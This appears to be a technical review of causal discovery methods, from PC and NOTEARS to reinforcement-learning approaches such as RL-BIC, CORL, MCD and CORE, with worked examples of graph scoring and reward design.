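# Training Reinforcement Learning Agents to Carry Out Causal Discovery

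## Causal discovery and what it means to learn the procedure

Causal discovery means working out which variables in a system cause which others, using measurements, experiments, or both. Geneticists use it to trace which genes regulate which, and researchers in ecology, epidemiology and neuroscience ask similar questions about their own data. Since the 1990s, statisticians and computer scientists have written algorithms for this task whose steps people work out in advance. In a newer approach, researchers instead train a neural network on many artificial systems whose causes they know, then freeze its weights and apply it to a system that was not in its training data.

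### Graphs, mechanisms and interventions

Suppose two variables, X and Y, rise and fall together. A causal graph has an arrow from X to Y if X directly causes Y, and it contains no cycles, so no variable can cause itself, even indirectly. Two variables therefore allow three graphs: X → Y, Y → X, and no arrow. In *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) explain that an arrow from X to Y means that, with every other variable in the graph held fixed, X and Y vary together if someone forces X to vary, but not if someone forces Y to vary.

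A structural causal model adds the equations that generate the data. Each variable has a mechanism, an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. Suppose X is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y equals X plus independent noise of variance 1. Now suppose a second model that runs the other way: Y is noise with variance 2, and X equals half of Y plus noise of variance 1/2. The two models produce exactly the same joint distribution, so no quantity of measurements will separate them. (With noise that is not normal, the shape of the data can sometimes give the direction away, and Glymour and colleagues review a family of methods that rely on this.)

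Intervening on X distinguishes the two models. The intervention do(X = c) replaces the mechanism of X with the constant c, which removes every arrow into X. Under do(X = 10), the average of Y rises to 10 in the first model and stays at 0 in the second.

With three variables, some causal structures can be distinguished using observational data alone. In a chain, X → Y → Z, and in a fork, X ← Y → Z, X and Z are correlated, but the correlation vanishes among cases with the same value of Y, which means that X and Z are conditionally independent given Y. In a collider, X → Y ← Z, X and Z are independent but become dependent after conditioning on Y. Zhu, Tay and Zhang explain in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (2026) that algorithms use this difference to find colliders, whereas chains and forks give the same results on every independence test. The chain, the reversed chain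 and the fork make up a Markov equivalence class, a set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences.

We can extend the example above by adding a variable Z, equal to Y plus fresh noise, to both models. The first model becomes a chain and the second a fork, but they still produce identical observational data. Under do(Y = 10), Z averages 10 in both, while X averages 0 in the chain and 5 in the fork. Under do(Z = 10), X and Y don't change in either model, so the experiment can't distinguish them. The choice of which variable to intervene on therefore matters a good deal when experiments are expensive.

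Three variables allow 25 causal graphs: one with no arrows, six with one, twelve with two, and six with three. Observation alone can distinguish only 11 classes of these graphs, and the six graphs with three arrows all fall into the same class. With more variables, there are soon too many graphs to score one by one. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* gives 543 graphs on four variables, 29,281 on five and about 5.2 × 10^26 on twelve.

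Inferring a graph from independences also requires assumptions. The analyst usually assumes that no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones, and that the data are faithful to the graph, meaning that every independence in the data comes from a missing connection. Faithfulness fails if, for example, X raises Z directly and lowers it by the same amount through Y. The two effects cancel, so X and Z look unrelated even though they are connected in the graph.

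### How hand-designed algorithms work

The PC algorithm starts by connecting every pair of variables with an undirected edge, then uses independence tests to remove edges. Glymour and colleagues illustrate it on four variables whose true graph is X → Z ← Y with a further arrow Z → W. PC deletes X–Y because X and Y are independent, then X–W and Y–W because each pair is independent given Z. It continues with larger conditioning sets until no test removes another edge. It then looks for colliders. X and Y are independent without conditioning on Z, so Z must be their common effect, which gives X → Z ← Y. The last edge must run Z → W, since an arrow from W into Z would create further colliders that the tests have ruled out. On many other graphs, some edges stay undirected, and the output represents an equivalence class of graphs. PC finds the right class given unlimited data and correct assumptions,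 but with limited data, one wrong test early on can cause errors in later steps.

Greedy Equivalence Search, or GES, replaces the tests with a score that rewards fit to the data and penalizes each arrow. It moves between equivalence classes, starting with no arrows. At each step it makes the addition that raises the score most, and when no addition raises the score, it makes deletions in the same way. Chickering (2002) proved in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search* that, in the limit of large samples, GES does not get stuck on a mediocre answer as greedy searches often do, provided some causal graph captures exactly the independences in the data. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) presents a variant that was faster and more accurate than GES.

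NOTEARS turns the search into a problem for calculus. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, describe a linear system on d variables by a d × d matrix of weights W, where a nonzero entry stands for an arrow. Their method minimises the squared error of predicting each variable from its direct causes, plus a penalty that keeps the weights few and small. The hard part is ruling out cycles, ordinarily a yes-or-no condition that an optimiser cannot follow downhill. They found a smooth function that equals zero exactly when the graph has no cycle:

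h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d

Here W∘W squares each entry, and the trace of the matrix exponential adds up all the routes from a variable back to itself, counting longer routes less. For two variables, with weight a on X → Y and b on Y → X, h is e^(ab) + e^(−ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero. A standard optimiser drives h to zero while reducing the error, and a final step deletes the small weights. The method guarantees only a local optimum, which may not be the best graph.

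NOTEARS can return a single graph even from observational data because it relies on an assumption about noise. On the two-variable example above, with a light penalty, it would choose X → Y whichever model produced the data, because that direction leaves a total error variance of 2 and the other leaves 2.5. The choice is right if the noise terms have equal variance, but it can be wrong otherwise.

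ENCO and DCDI add interventional data. Both rely on the idea that a true mechanism still holds when someone intervenes elsewhere in the system, whereas a formula that predicts a cause from its effect fails when someone sets the effect directly. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (Lippe, Cohen and Gavves, 2021) introduced ENCO, which learns two numbers for each pair of variables, one for whether a connection exists and one for its direction. ENCO alternates between two stages. It first uses observational data to train a neural network for each variable to predict it from various subsets of the others. It then samples candidate graphs, checks how well the networks predict interventional data under each graph, and adjusts the two numbers, changing the one for direction only when an experiment has targeted one of the pair. Lippe and colleagues prove that, given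 interventions on every variable, ENCO converges to the correct graph under stated conditions. In their experiments, it made fewer than one error on graphs of 1,000 variables in under nine hours.

*Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2020) introduces DCDI, which keeps the acyclicity constraint from NOTEARS but models each mechanism with a neural network. A mask representing the graph switches the network's inputs on and off. Each mechanism uses the same parameters in every experiment except those that target its variable, so graphs whose mechanisms stay constant across the other experiments score best. DCDI also accepts imperfect interventions, which change a mechanism without cutting the variable off from its causes, such as partly suppressing a gene instead of knocking it out. In theory, the best-scoring graph belongs to the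 interventional equivalence class, the smaller set of graphs left after the experiments rule out the others. This set contains only one graph if the experiments have targeted every variable in turn.

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the current families of methods and observes that "no method is assumption-free". The five algorithms here also share two practical limits. They take the dataset as given, so someone must decide which experiments to run, and they start from scratch on each new system, even if they have already solved many similar ones.

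### Two loops of learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation from its environment at each step and takes an action. Its policy is the function that maps what it has seen so far to its next action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, a run of steps with a beginning and an end. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) connects this to causality through Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing, which is observing a system left alone, and doing, which is observing it when someone acts on it. The two give different kinds of information, and a reinforcement learning agent typically gathers the second.

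For causal discovery, the environment can be a structural causal model, an action can be an intervention such as do(Y = 10), and the reward can depend on how closely the agent's graph matches the true one. The environment is partially observable because the agent observes the values of the variables but not the arrows or the mechanisms. The policy therefore needs some form of memory, since a single reading means little without its history. In the example above, a value of 5 for X points to the fork only if the agent remembers that it has just set Y to 10.

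An agent trained on one system would learn only that system's graph. Some researchers use reinforcement learning this way, to search for the best graph for a single dataset, and they must restart training for each new dataset. To learn a procedure, an agent must train on many systems, which involves two loops. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out the general scheme. In the outer loop, the training program repeatedly draws a system, lets the policy work on it for an episode, computes the reward and adjusts the network's weights slightly. In the inner loop, the agent gathers evidence about the current system within an episode. After training, the researchers freeze the weights and only the inner loop continues to run.

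A recurrent network can learn even when its weights are frozen, because it carries its internal activations forward from step to step. In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues used such a network, with the weights encoding a learning algorithm and the activations storing what has been learned so far. Much later work adopted this approach. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes the same arrangement, and *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied it to causal problems. Two later systems, MCD and CORE, train the policy to output a causal graph as well as to choose interventions.

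Training such a procedure takes a lot of time and computation, but this is amortised because each later system needs only a quick pass through the network. The reward compares the agent's graph with the true one, so researchers have to train on systems whose graphs they already know, which in practice they generate by computer. The learned procedure is therefore fitted to the statistics of those systems, and *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* claims efficient learning only on problems "in or near the training distribution". The procedure may also look nothing like the algorithm that trained it, or like PC or GES. Because nobody wrote down its steps, it has no proof like Chickering's, and researchers have to judge it largely by its results on test graphs.

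### Scoring a graph, and the empty-graph baseline

The usual measure of those results is the structural Hamming distance, or SHD, the number of edge errors in an estimated graph. Lower is better. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013) defines it as the number of pairs of variables whose connection differs between the two graphs, so a reversed arrow counts as one error. A program that compares the two lists of arrows will instead find one arrow missing and one superfluous, and count two. If the truth is the chain X → Y → Z, the choice has these effects:

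| Estimated graph | Error | SHD, reversal counted once | SHD, reversal counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | none | 0 | 0 |
| X → Y, Z unconnected | one arrow missing | 1 | 1 |
| X ← Y → Z | one arrow reversed | 1 | 2 |
| X ← Y ← Z | both arrows reversed | 2 | 4 |
| no arrows | both arrows missing | 2 | 2 |

The first, third and fourth rows form one Markov equivalence class. A method that identified this class from observation and then picked a member at random would average 1 under single counting. Under double counting it would average 2, no better than a method that returned no arrows.

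Papers still differ on how many errors a reversal counts as. *Structural Agnostic Modeling* (2018) counts it as one, and so does *Composable Causality* (2026), a benchmarking toolkit that explicitly subtracts the duplicate. *Latent-Space Causal Discovery from Indirect Neuroimaging Observations* (2026) counts it as two, on the ground that a reversal does more damage to a causal reading. Sauter, Acar and François-Lavet, who introduced MCD in *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Causal Discovery* (2022), also count two. *Evaluating structure learning algorithms with a balanced scoring function* (2019) discusses a measure that counts only half an error, because the method has at least found the connection. Scores from different papers can be compared only after checking which rule each paper uses.

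Under either rule, the empty graph's score equals the number of arrows in the true graph. This averages 1.92 across all 25 graphs on three variables, which is low for an answer that uses no data. Methods are usually compared with randomly drawn graphs, which are much easier to beat because they add wrong arrows as well as missing true ones. In the 2022 tests of MCD on three variables, random graphs averaged 4.43 errors and ENCO averaged 3.18, a result that Sauter and colleagues found unexpected. They did not include the empty graph, but it would have beaten ENCO in these tests, because a three-variable graph has at most three arrows and the empty graph could not have scored worse than 3 on any test system.

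Sauter, Botteghi and colleagues (2024) include the empty graph as a baseline in *CORE*. On their three-variable test graphs, the empty graph averaged 1.80 errors and random graphs 3.29. A retrained MCD averaged 1.85, which they attribute partly to limited tuning. On sparse ten-variable graphs, the gap between the baselines was wider, with 7.0 errors for the empty graph and 14.85 for random graphs. A learned procedure that beats random graphs may therefore have learned little more than to draw few arrows, which a comparison with the empty graph would reveal.

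A method can also improve its score by drawing roughly the right number of arrows, even in the wrong places. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) controls for this by generating a random graph with the same number of arrows as each estimate and recording how often the random graph does at least as well. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) instead shuffles the variable names on a graph, which preserves its shape, and compares how well the original and shuffled versions account for the independences in the data. In many of the paper's settings, graphs from established discovery algorithms did not do significantly better than the shuffled ones.

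## Reinforcement learning as a search for one graph

Researchers must first choose whether to train the agent to find a single graph or, as in MCD and CORE, to learn a procedure it can use on new systems. *Causal Process Models* (2025) distinguishes CORE, which chooses interventions, from several methods whose policies search for the graph that scores best on a given dataset. The two uses are easy to confuse because in both, researchers train a policy on rewards and report errors against a true graph.

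*Causal Discovery with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Ng and Chen, 2019) started the line of work that uses reinforcement learning to search for a graph. Its method, RL-BIC, takes a fixed table of observations, runs no experiments, and returns one graph.

### How RL-BIC generates and scores graphs

At each training step, the program draws 64 random rows from the dataset and gives the network a list of 64 values for each variable. An encoder, built from the same attention layers as a language model, turns each list into a vector that also reflects the values of the other variables. A decoder then takes every ordered pair of variables i and j and computes

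g_ij = uᵀ tanh(W₁ enc_i + W₂ enc_j)

Here enc_i is the encoder's vector for variable i, and training adjusts u, W₁ and W₂. A logistic function converts g_ij into the probability of an arrow from i to j. A value of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a value of −10 gives about 1 in 22,000. The program includes each arrow at random with its own probability, which produces a whole directed graph, so an episode consists of a single action.

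The program scores the graph with the Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC, a score of the kind that GES uses. If the mechanisms are linear, the score is

S(G) = Σᵢ m log(RSSᵢ/m) + k log m

where m is the number of observations, k is the number of arrows, and RSSᵢ is the squared error that remains after a regression predicts variable i from its direct causes in G. Lower is better. With 5,000 observations, an arrow costs 8.5 points, so it pays for itself if it cuts the error on its target by about 0.17%. Some very weak arrows can survive a charge that small, and RL-BIC removes them in a separate step at the end.

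Because the program draws the arrows independently, they can form cycles. The reward discourages this with two penalties:

reward = −[S(G) + λ₁ · I(G has a cycle) + λ₂ · h(A)]

I equals 1 if the graph has a cycle and 0 otherwise. A is the matrix of arrows, with a 1 for each arrow and a 0 elsewhere, and h is the acyclicity function from NOTEARS. Neither penalty works well alone. The flat penalty is the same for a graph with every possible arrow as for one whose only cycle is a pair of variables pointing at each other, even though deleting one arrow would make the latter acyclic. The graph with every arrow usually fits the data better, so the agent would favour it. The function h differs between these graphs, but it is tiny for long cycles. It equals 1.09 for a loop between two variables and about 0.000000025 for a single loop through twelve.

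Zhu and colleagues prove that, with large enough penalties, the graph with the highest reward is also the acyclic graph with the best score. In practice, however, large penalties at the start made the agent settle early on acyclic graphs that fit the data poorly. The program therefore starts with weak penalties and strengthens them every 1,000 steps.

Training uses an actor-critic method. The actor is the graph generator, and the critic is a second, smaller network that predicts the reward. Training makes the choices that produced a graph more likely if its reward is higher than the critic predicted, and less likely if it is lower. An extra term favours randomness, which keeps the policy from settling too soon. At 64 graphs per step, 20,000 steps produce 1.28 million graphs, many of them repeats. In one run on a twelve-variable problem, the policy generated 683,784 different graphs, a tiny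 fraction of the acyclic graphs on twelve variables. After pruning, the best of them matched the true graph exactly.

### Why the trained network is of no further use

RL-BIC selects the graph with the best reward among all those it generated during training, and does not use the final policy to produce its answer. It then prunes the selected graph. For linear data, it deletes every arrow whose regression coefficient is below 0.3.

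During training, every input to the network was a sample from the same table, and the same graph was always the best answer. The network can therefore earn the maximum reward by storing that graph in its weights and ignoring the input. Someone could give the network data from another system, but it would probably produce something close to the old graph. An agent that is given a new system in every episode can't rely on memorising one graph, because that graph would usually be wrong.

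An advantage of searching for one graph is that the reward comes from the fit to the data, so RL-BIC can train directly on real measurements without a known true graph. It also avoids distribution shift because it is only applied to the dataset it trained on. However, each dataset requires a full training run, which took about three hours for 30 variables in later tests of RL-BIC2, a variant with a different score.

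### What the search adds and what the score adds

RL-BIC2 has the same network and training method as RL-BIC, but its score assumes that all noise terms have equal variance:

S₂(G) = md log(Σᵢ RSSᵢ/(md)) + k log m

where d is the number of variables. In tests on twelve-variable linear systems with about 33 arrows each, RL-BIC2 recovered every graph without error. RL-BIC averaged 17.4 errors when the noise was non-Gaussian and 22.2 when it was Gaussian. (All the studies in this section count a reversed arrow once.) The change of score accounts for the entire difference.

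The two-variable example from the previous section shows how this can happen. The graph X → Y leaves error variances of 1 and 1, while Y → X leaves 2 and 1/2. RL-BIC adds the logarithms of the two variances, which gives 0 for both graphs, so they tie. RL-BIC2 averages the variances before taking the logarithm. The averages are 1 and 1.25, which puts X → Y ahead by about 2,230 points with 5,000 observations. RL-BIC2 gets the direction from its assumption about noise, as NOTEARS does, and the assumption was true in these tests.

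Ties of this kind explain only some of RL-BIC's errors. Zhu and colleagues also ran tests in which the noise variances ranged from 0.5 to 2. In the Gaussian case, each Markov equivalence class contained at most five graphs, all within three errors of the true graph. But RL-BIC found only 68% of the true arrows, while RL-BIC2 found 93% even though its assumption of equal variances was false. RL-BIC's search had probably stopped at graphs well short of the best score. If so, the equal-variance score also makes good graphs easier to find.

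The ranking reversed on ten-variable systems whose mechanisms were smooth, nonlinear functions drawn at random from Gaussian processes. RL-BIC averaged 6.2 errors and RL-BIC2 averaged 12.0. A user with real data has to choose between the scores without knowing which case applies.

RL-BIC and GES both used a BIC score, so comparing them helps isolate the contribution of the search. On the twelve-variable systems with equal noise variances, RL-BIC found 71% of the true arrows with non-Gaussian noise and 66% with Gaussian noise, while GES found 25% and 24%. Pruning can't have caused this gap, because it only removes arrows. The comparison also favored GES by counting its undirected edges as correct wherever a true arrow existed. The graphs were dense and the data finite, so Chickering's proof about GES in the large-sample limit did not guarantee that it would succeed here. However, RL-BIC could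 score over a million graphs, whereas GES stops once no single change improves its score. The result shows that a broader search helps, but not whether the neural network was necessary.

Reinforcement learning also widens the choice of scores, because RL-BIC needs only a score's value, while NOTEARS needs the score to be differentiable. On ten-variable systems with quadratic mechanisms, RL-BIC2 found 98% of the true arrows. A version of NOTEARS that Zhu and colleagues adapted to quadratic functions found 79%, with almost perfect results on more than half of the datasets and poor results on the rest.

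With 30 variables, RL-BIC2 no longer outperformed NOTEARS. On linear, non-Gaussian data, it averaged 19.8 errors, compared with 17.2 for NOTEARS, and its results varied more from one dataset to the next. For this test, the researchers doubled the number of training steps and started g_ij near −10 for every pair, so that the first graphs had almost no arrows. That starting point used their knowledge that the true graphs were sparse.

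They also tested the method on the Sachs data, a common benchmark with 853 observations of 11 proteins and phospholipids in human immune cells. The reference graph has 17 arrows, so an empty graph has an SHD of 17. RL-BIC2 drew ten arrows, seven of them correct, for an SHD of 11. Two of the three wrong arrows must be reversals, which count as one error each, because ten missing arrows and three extra ones would give an SHD of 13. NOTEARS had an SHD of 19, which is worse than the empty graph.

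### Searching over orderings

Much of RL-BIC's search covers graphs with cycles, which can't be the answer. In *Ordering-Based Causal Discovery with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2021) avoid cycles by searching for an ordering of the variables in which causes come before their effects. Arrows can only run from earlier variables to later ones, so no cycle is possible. Twelve variables have about 479 million orderings, compared with 5.2 × 10^26 acyclic graphs.

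CORL builds an ordering of the variables one at a time. At each step, the policy picks an unplaced variable, and the program regresses it on all the variables already placed. In the better of the two versions, the agent immediately receives a reward based on the quality of that fit, which gives it more guidance than a single reward at the end. After the search, the program takes the best ordering, draws every arrow it allows, and prunes the weak ones.

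On 30-variable linear systems with about 60 arrows, CORL averaged 4.4 errors, against 14.2 for NOTEARS and 17.8 for RL-BIC2. With 100 variables and about 200 arrows, CORL averaged 18.6 errors and NOTEARS 72.6. RL-BIC2 hadn't converged after 15 hours, and its graphs averaged 271 errors, more than an empty graph would have had. With 150 variables, the largest test, CORL averaged 38.3 errors and NOTEARS 50.8. But CORL took about seven hours on 100 variables, while NOTEARS took one. On 30-variable systems with curved mechanisms, CORL did slightly worse than CAM, a hand-designed algorithm that also searches over orderings.

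RCL-OG shrinks the search further. In *Reinforcement Causal Structure Learning on Order Graph*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2022) observe that the next choice depends on which variables are already in the list, but not on their order. Twelve variables have only 4,096 such sets. A small dataset may support many orderings almost equally well, so RCL-OG, unlike CORL, estimates a probability for each ordering instead of committing to one. It trains networks to estimate the value of placing a given variable next, which is the score of that step multiplied by the total value of all the ways to complete the list. Dividing each value by the sum for all available choices gives the probability of choosing that variable.

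With five variables, the researchers could enumerate all 120 orderings, and the networks' probabilities closely matched the exact ones. The match was weaker with nine variables, because training could no longer visit every set. On 40-variable graphs, RCL-OG needed about 36,000 orderings to find 97% of the true arrows, while CORL needed about 74,000.

### Tree search without a neural network

*Tree search in DAG space with model-based reinforcement learning for causal discovery* (Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) returns to searching over causal graphs, which take the form of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs). Its method, CD-UCT, adds one arrow at a time, as GES does in its first phase, but looks further ahead. The paper shows why this matters with an example in which one pair of arrows improves the score by 1 in total and another pair improves it by 2. The first arrow adds 0.5 on its own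 in the first pair, but only 0.1 in the second. A greedy algorithm takes the arrow worth 0.5 and may miss the better pair.

CD-UCT estimates the value of an arrow by completing the graph many times with random arrows and recording the scores. It most often tries the arrows with the highest average scores, after adding a bonus for those it has seldom tried. To prevent cycles, it keeps a list of forbidden arrows. After adding A → B, it forbids any arrow from B or B's descendants to A or A's ancestors, so it doesn't have to recheck the whole graph for cycles.

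The method has no neural network and learns only the running averages in its search tree. With the same score and number of evaluations as RL-BIC, it found substantially better graphs. It also matched RL-BIC's results with about one hundredth of the evaluations, which reduced the running time from hours to minutes. This suggests that RL-BIC beat GES because it examined many more graphs, and that its network was a fairly inefficient way to choose them.

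### Policies that cannot produce cycles

*Reinforcement Learning for Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2024) introduces ALIAS, originally called REACT. Like RL-BIC, it generates a whole graph in one step, but its graphs can't contain cycles. Its policy outputs a list of real numbers. Some give each variable a position on a line, and the rest act as switches for the possible connections. An arrow appears between two variables only if their switch is on, and all arrows point the same way along the line. A cycle would need an arrow pointing back, so none can form. Every acyclic graph corresponds to some list of numbers, so the search doesn't exclude the right answer.

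On linear systems with 200 variables and about 400 arrows, ALIAS averaged 2.0 errors, while DAGMA, a successor to NOTEARS, averaged 9.6. On dense 30-variable graphs with an average of eight direct causes per variable, ALIAS averaged 0.2 errors and CORL averaged 82.4.

These comparisons depend heavily on how the researchers generate the data. On 30-variable graphs with about 150 arrows, CORL averaged 37.6 errors in the tests by Wang and colleagues and 131.8 in an earlier version of the ALIAS paper. The later tests used stronger effects and 1,000 observations instead of 3,000. Duong and colleagues suggest that CORL performs poorly because it regresses each variable on everything before it, which becomes unreliable with many predictors and little data. Darvariu and colleagues point out that variances in simulated data often increase from causes to effects, which gives clues to the ordering.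 Tests on such data may therefore overstate how well several of these methods work.

The Sachs data do not have that problem, and the methods' results on them are much closer together. The table gives each method's result from the paper that introduced it.

| Method | What it searches | Most variables tested | SHD on Sachs data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-BIC2 | all directed graphs, with penalties for cycles | 30 | 11 |
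| CORL | orderings | 150 | 11 |
| RCL-OG | sets of variables already placed | 40 | 11 |
| CD-UCT | acyclic graphs, one arrow at a time | 50 | 10.6 (average of 100 runs) |
| ALIAS | acyclic graphs, all arrows at once | 200 | 10 |

Differences of one error mean little, because the same method's score can vary by more than that between papers. CORL scored 13 when Yang and colleagues tested it, and RCL-OG scored 13 in the earlier version of the ALIAS paper. In that version, PC and GES both scored 11, again with credit for undirected edges. On the one real dataset used to test all five methods, reinforcement learning has thus brought little or no improvement over algorithms from the 1990s and early 2000s.

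### Whether any of these policies carries over to new data

None of these papers reports freezing a trained policy and using it to infer the graph of a new system. The design of ALIAS rules this out because the data enter only through the reward, so the policy receives no input that distinguishes one dataset from another. CD-UCT has no trained policy to transfer. RCL-OG keeps its networks after training, but uses them to sample more orderings for the same dataset.

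*MARLIN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is designed for online applications, where a method must update its graph efficiently. It combines a "state-specific" agent with a "state-invariant" one in a system that learns incrementally. Continuing to learn is a different task from applying frozen weights to an unrelated system.

CORL comes closest to reusing a trained policy. Wang and colleagues say they chose reinforcement learning as a search strategy because causal discovery problems differ so much in their mechanisms, types of data and graphs. But they also generated 30-variable systems with known graphs, trained a policy on them with supervised learning, and used its weights as the starting point for new datasets with 100 variables. The reward rose faster than it did from random weights, so the policy had learned something that carried over to the larger systems. CORL still trained on each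 new dataset, and the researchers give no error counts for the pretrained policy without this further training.

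## Setting the task: observations, actions and rewards

A trained policy can be useful on a new system only if its inputs contain information about that system. MCD and CORE, which share two authors, therefore give the agent a different causal system in every episode. The agent draws the system's causal graph while experimenting on it. The two designs differ in how they combine experimenting with drawing, when the agent receives its reward, and how it remembers earlier results.

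### What the agent observes

Sauter and colleagues formulate CORE's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that can't see the full state of its environment. The state is the structural causal model, which consists of the true graph and the mechanisms currently in force. An intervention changes the state, and the agent then observes a single value for each variable.

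Take a system in which X₀ is always 3 and X₁ is half of X₀. If the agent doesn't intervene, it observes (3, 1.5). Under do(X₀ = 20) it observes (20, 10), and under do(X₁ = 20) it observes (3, 20), so X₀ affects X₁ but not the reverse. No single observation would have been enough. A system in which X₁ is always 1.5, whatever X₀ does, would also produce (3, 1.5). The policy therefore acts on the whole history of the episode,

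h_t = [x₀, a₀, …, x_t, a_t]

where x_t is the sample at step t and a_t is the action.

Each intervention ends when the next one begins, so the agent cannot hold one variable fixed while it changes another. It must therefore compare several experiments to separate direct from indirect effects.

In MCD, Sauter and colleagues add three things to the n sampled values in each observation: n indicators that mark which variable the agent has just set, a code for the graph it has drawn so far, and the fraction of the episode that has passed. The graph code has one number for each pair of variables: 0 for no arrow, 0.5 for an arrow from the lower-numbered variable to the higher, and 1 for the opposite direction. For example, the graph X₀ → X₂ → X₁ becomes [0, 0.5, 1], for the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2). In total, an observation has 2n + n(n−1)/2 + 1 numbers, which is 10 for three variables and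 66 for ten.

MCD must include the agent's current graph in the observations because every episode starts from a random graph. CORE always starts from an empty graph, so the agent can reconstruct its current graph from the edits in the history alone.

Researchers have often written such environments from scratch for each project. *CausalPlayground* (Sauter, Acar and Plaat, 2024) provides a library that wraps a structural causal model in Gymnasium, the standard interface for reinforcement learning environments. At each step, the library applies the chosen interventions, draws a sample, computes the observation and reward with functions the user can supply, then undoes the interventions.

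### Experiments and edits

At each step, an MCD agent picks one action from a single list. It can intervene on any of the n variables, observe without intervening, or edit its graph. An edit adds, deletes or reverses an arrow, and there are n(n−1) possible arrows, so the list has

n + 1 + 3n(n−1)

entries. Some edits make no sense at a given moment, such as deleting an arrow that isn't there. The program ignores these, and the step amounts to observing without intervening.

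At every step, a CORE agent picks one of n + 1 experiments (including no intervention) and one of 2n(n−1) + 1 edits, which are to add an arrow, remove one, or leave the graph alone. The program masks impossible edits so that the agent can't select them. Each possible arrow can be added only if it is absent and removed only if it is present, so n(n−1) + 1 edits remain.

| Variables | MCD: all actions | CORE: experiments | CORE: edits | CORE: edits after masking |
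|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| 5 | 66 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| 10 | 281 | 11 | 181 | 91 |

Both counts grow with the square of the number of variables, and Sauter and colleagues say that MCD would need better encodings to handle realistic systems. CORE helps to keep the problem manageable by choosing the experiment and the edit separately. With ten variables, it scores 192 values, while scoring every combination of experiment and edit would require 11 × 181 = 1,991.

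Making both choices at once also saves time. When the researchers compared the two systems, they gave CORE half as many steps as MCD, with 5 against 10 for three variables and 10 against 20 for five. A ten-variable CORE agent has 15 steps and makes at most one edit per step, so it can't draw more than 15 arrows, although a causal graph on ten variables can have 45. This limit rarely matters on the graphs they tested, which averaged seven arrows. But every mistake uses two edits, one to make it and one to undo it.

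Neither system forbids cycles. The true graph never has one, so any cycle the agent draws includes at least one wrong arrow, and the reward discourages it for that reason alone.

The agent chooses which variable to set but not the value, which is always 5 in MCD's main experiments and 20 in CORE's. Sauter and colleagues argue for a value that the undisturbed system is unlikely to produce, so that the agent can easily recognise the effect of an intervention. The episode length is also fixed, so the agent can't stop early when it has learned enough.

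### Rewarding a graph

MCD compares the agent's graph with the true one at the end of the episode. The agent loses one point for each error, with a reversed arrow counting as two, and gains 0.1 for every intervention it made along the way. Without discounting, the total is

0.1 × (number of interventions) − SHD(true graph, final graph)

The bonus is perhaps surprising, since experiments are usually expensive and one aim was to use few of them. Sauter and colleagues added it because it helped training, and they rely on the episode length to limit the number of experiments. On three variables, their best agent averaged 17 interventions in episodes of 20 steps. Those interventions earn 1.7 points, more than the penalty for one wrong arrow.

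CORE gives a reward after every edit. Adding an arrow earns +1 if the true graph contains it and −1 if it doesn't. The rewards are reversed for removing an arrow, and leaving the graph unchanged earns 0. Each reward equals the reduction in SHD that the edit produced, because the SHD is the number of missing arrows plus the number of superfluous ones. Adding a true arrow lowers the missing count by one, and adding a false arrow raises the superfluous count by one.

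Suppose the true graph is X → Y → Z and the agent has the five steps that CORE allows for three variables:

| Step | Edit | Reward | SHD afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | empty graph | | 2 |
| 1 | add X → Y | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | add Z → Y | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | remove Z → Y | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | add Y → Z | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 2, which is also the total reduction in SHD. This holds for any sequence of edits, because the intermediate values cancel. If G₀ is the starting graph, G_H is the final one and G* is the true one, then

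Σ [SHD(G*, G_{t−1}) − SHD(G*, G_t)] = SHD(G*, G₀) − SHD(G*, G_H)

The sum is correct only if a reversed arrow counts as two errors. If it counted as one, the SHD after step 2 would be 1, and the edit would have earned a reward of 0 instead of −1.

G₀ is the empty graph, so an agent that draws nothing earns 0, and the total reward is positive exactly when the agent beats that baseline. If the agent believes that an arrow exists with probability p, adding it earns 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. A given arrow is present in 32% of the 25 causal graphs on three variables, so adding it blindly loses 0.36 points on average. An agent that has learned only how common arrows are will therefore leave the graph empty.

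The cancellation also prevents an agent from accumulating reward by repeating a cycle of actions that achieves nothing. In CORE, adding a true arrow and removing it again earns +1 and then −1. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in reward design to extra rewards that lack this property. They proposed assigning each state a number, called its potential, and rewarding the agent with the change in potential as it moves between states. CORE's rewards have this form, with the negative of the SHD as the potential. Annadani, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar sum to train an agent that only chooses experiments, rewarding it when a separate network's graph improves.

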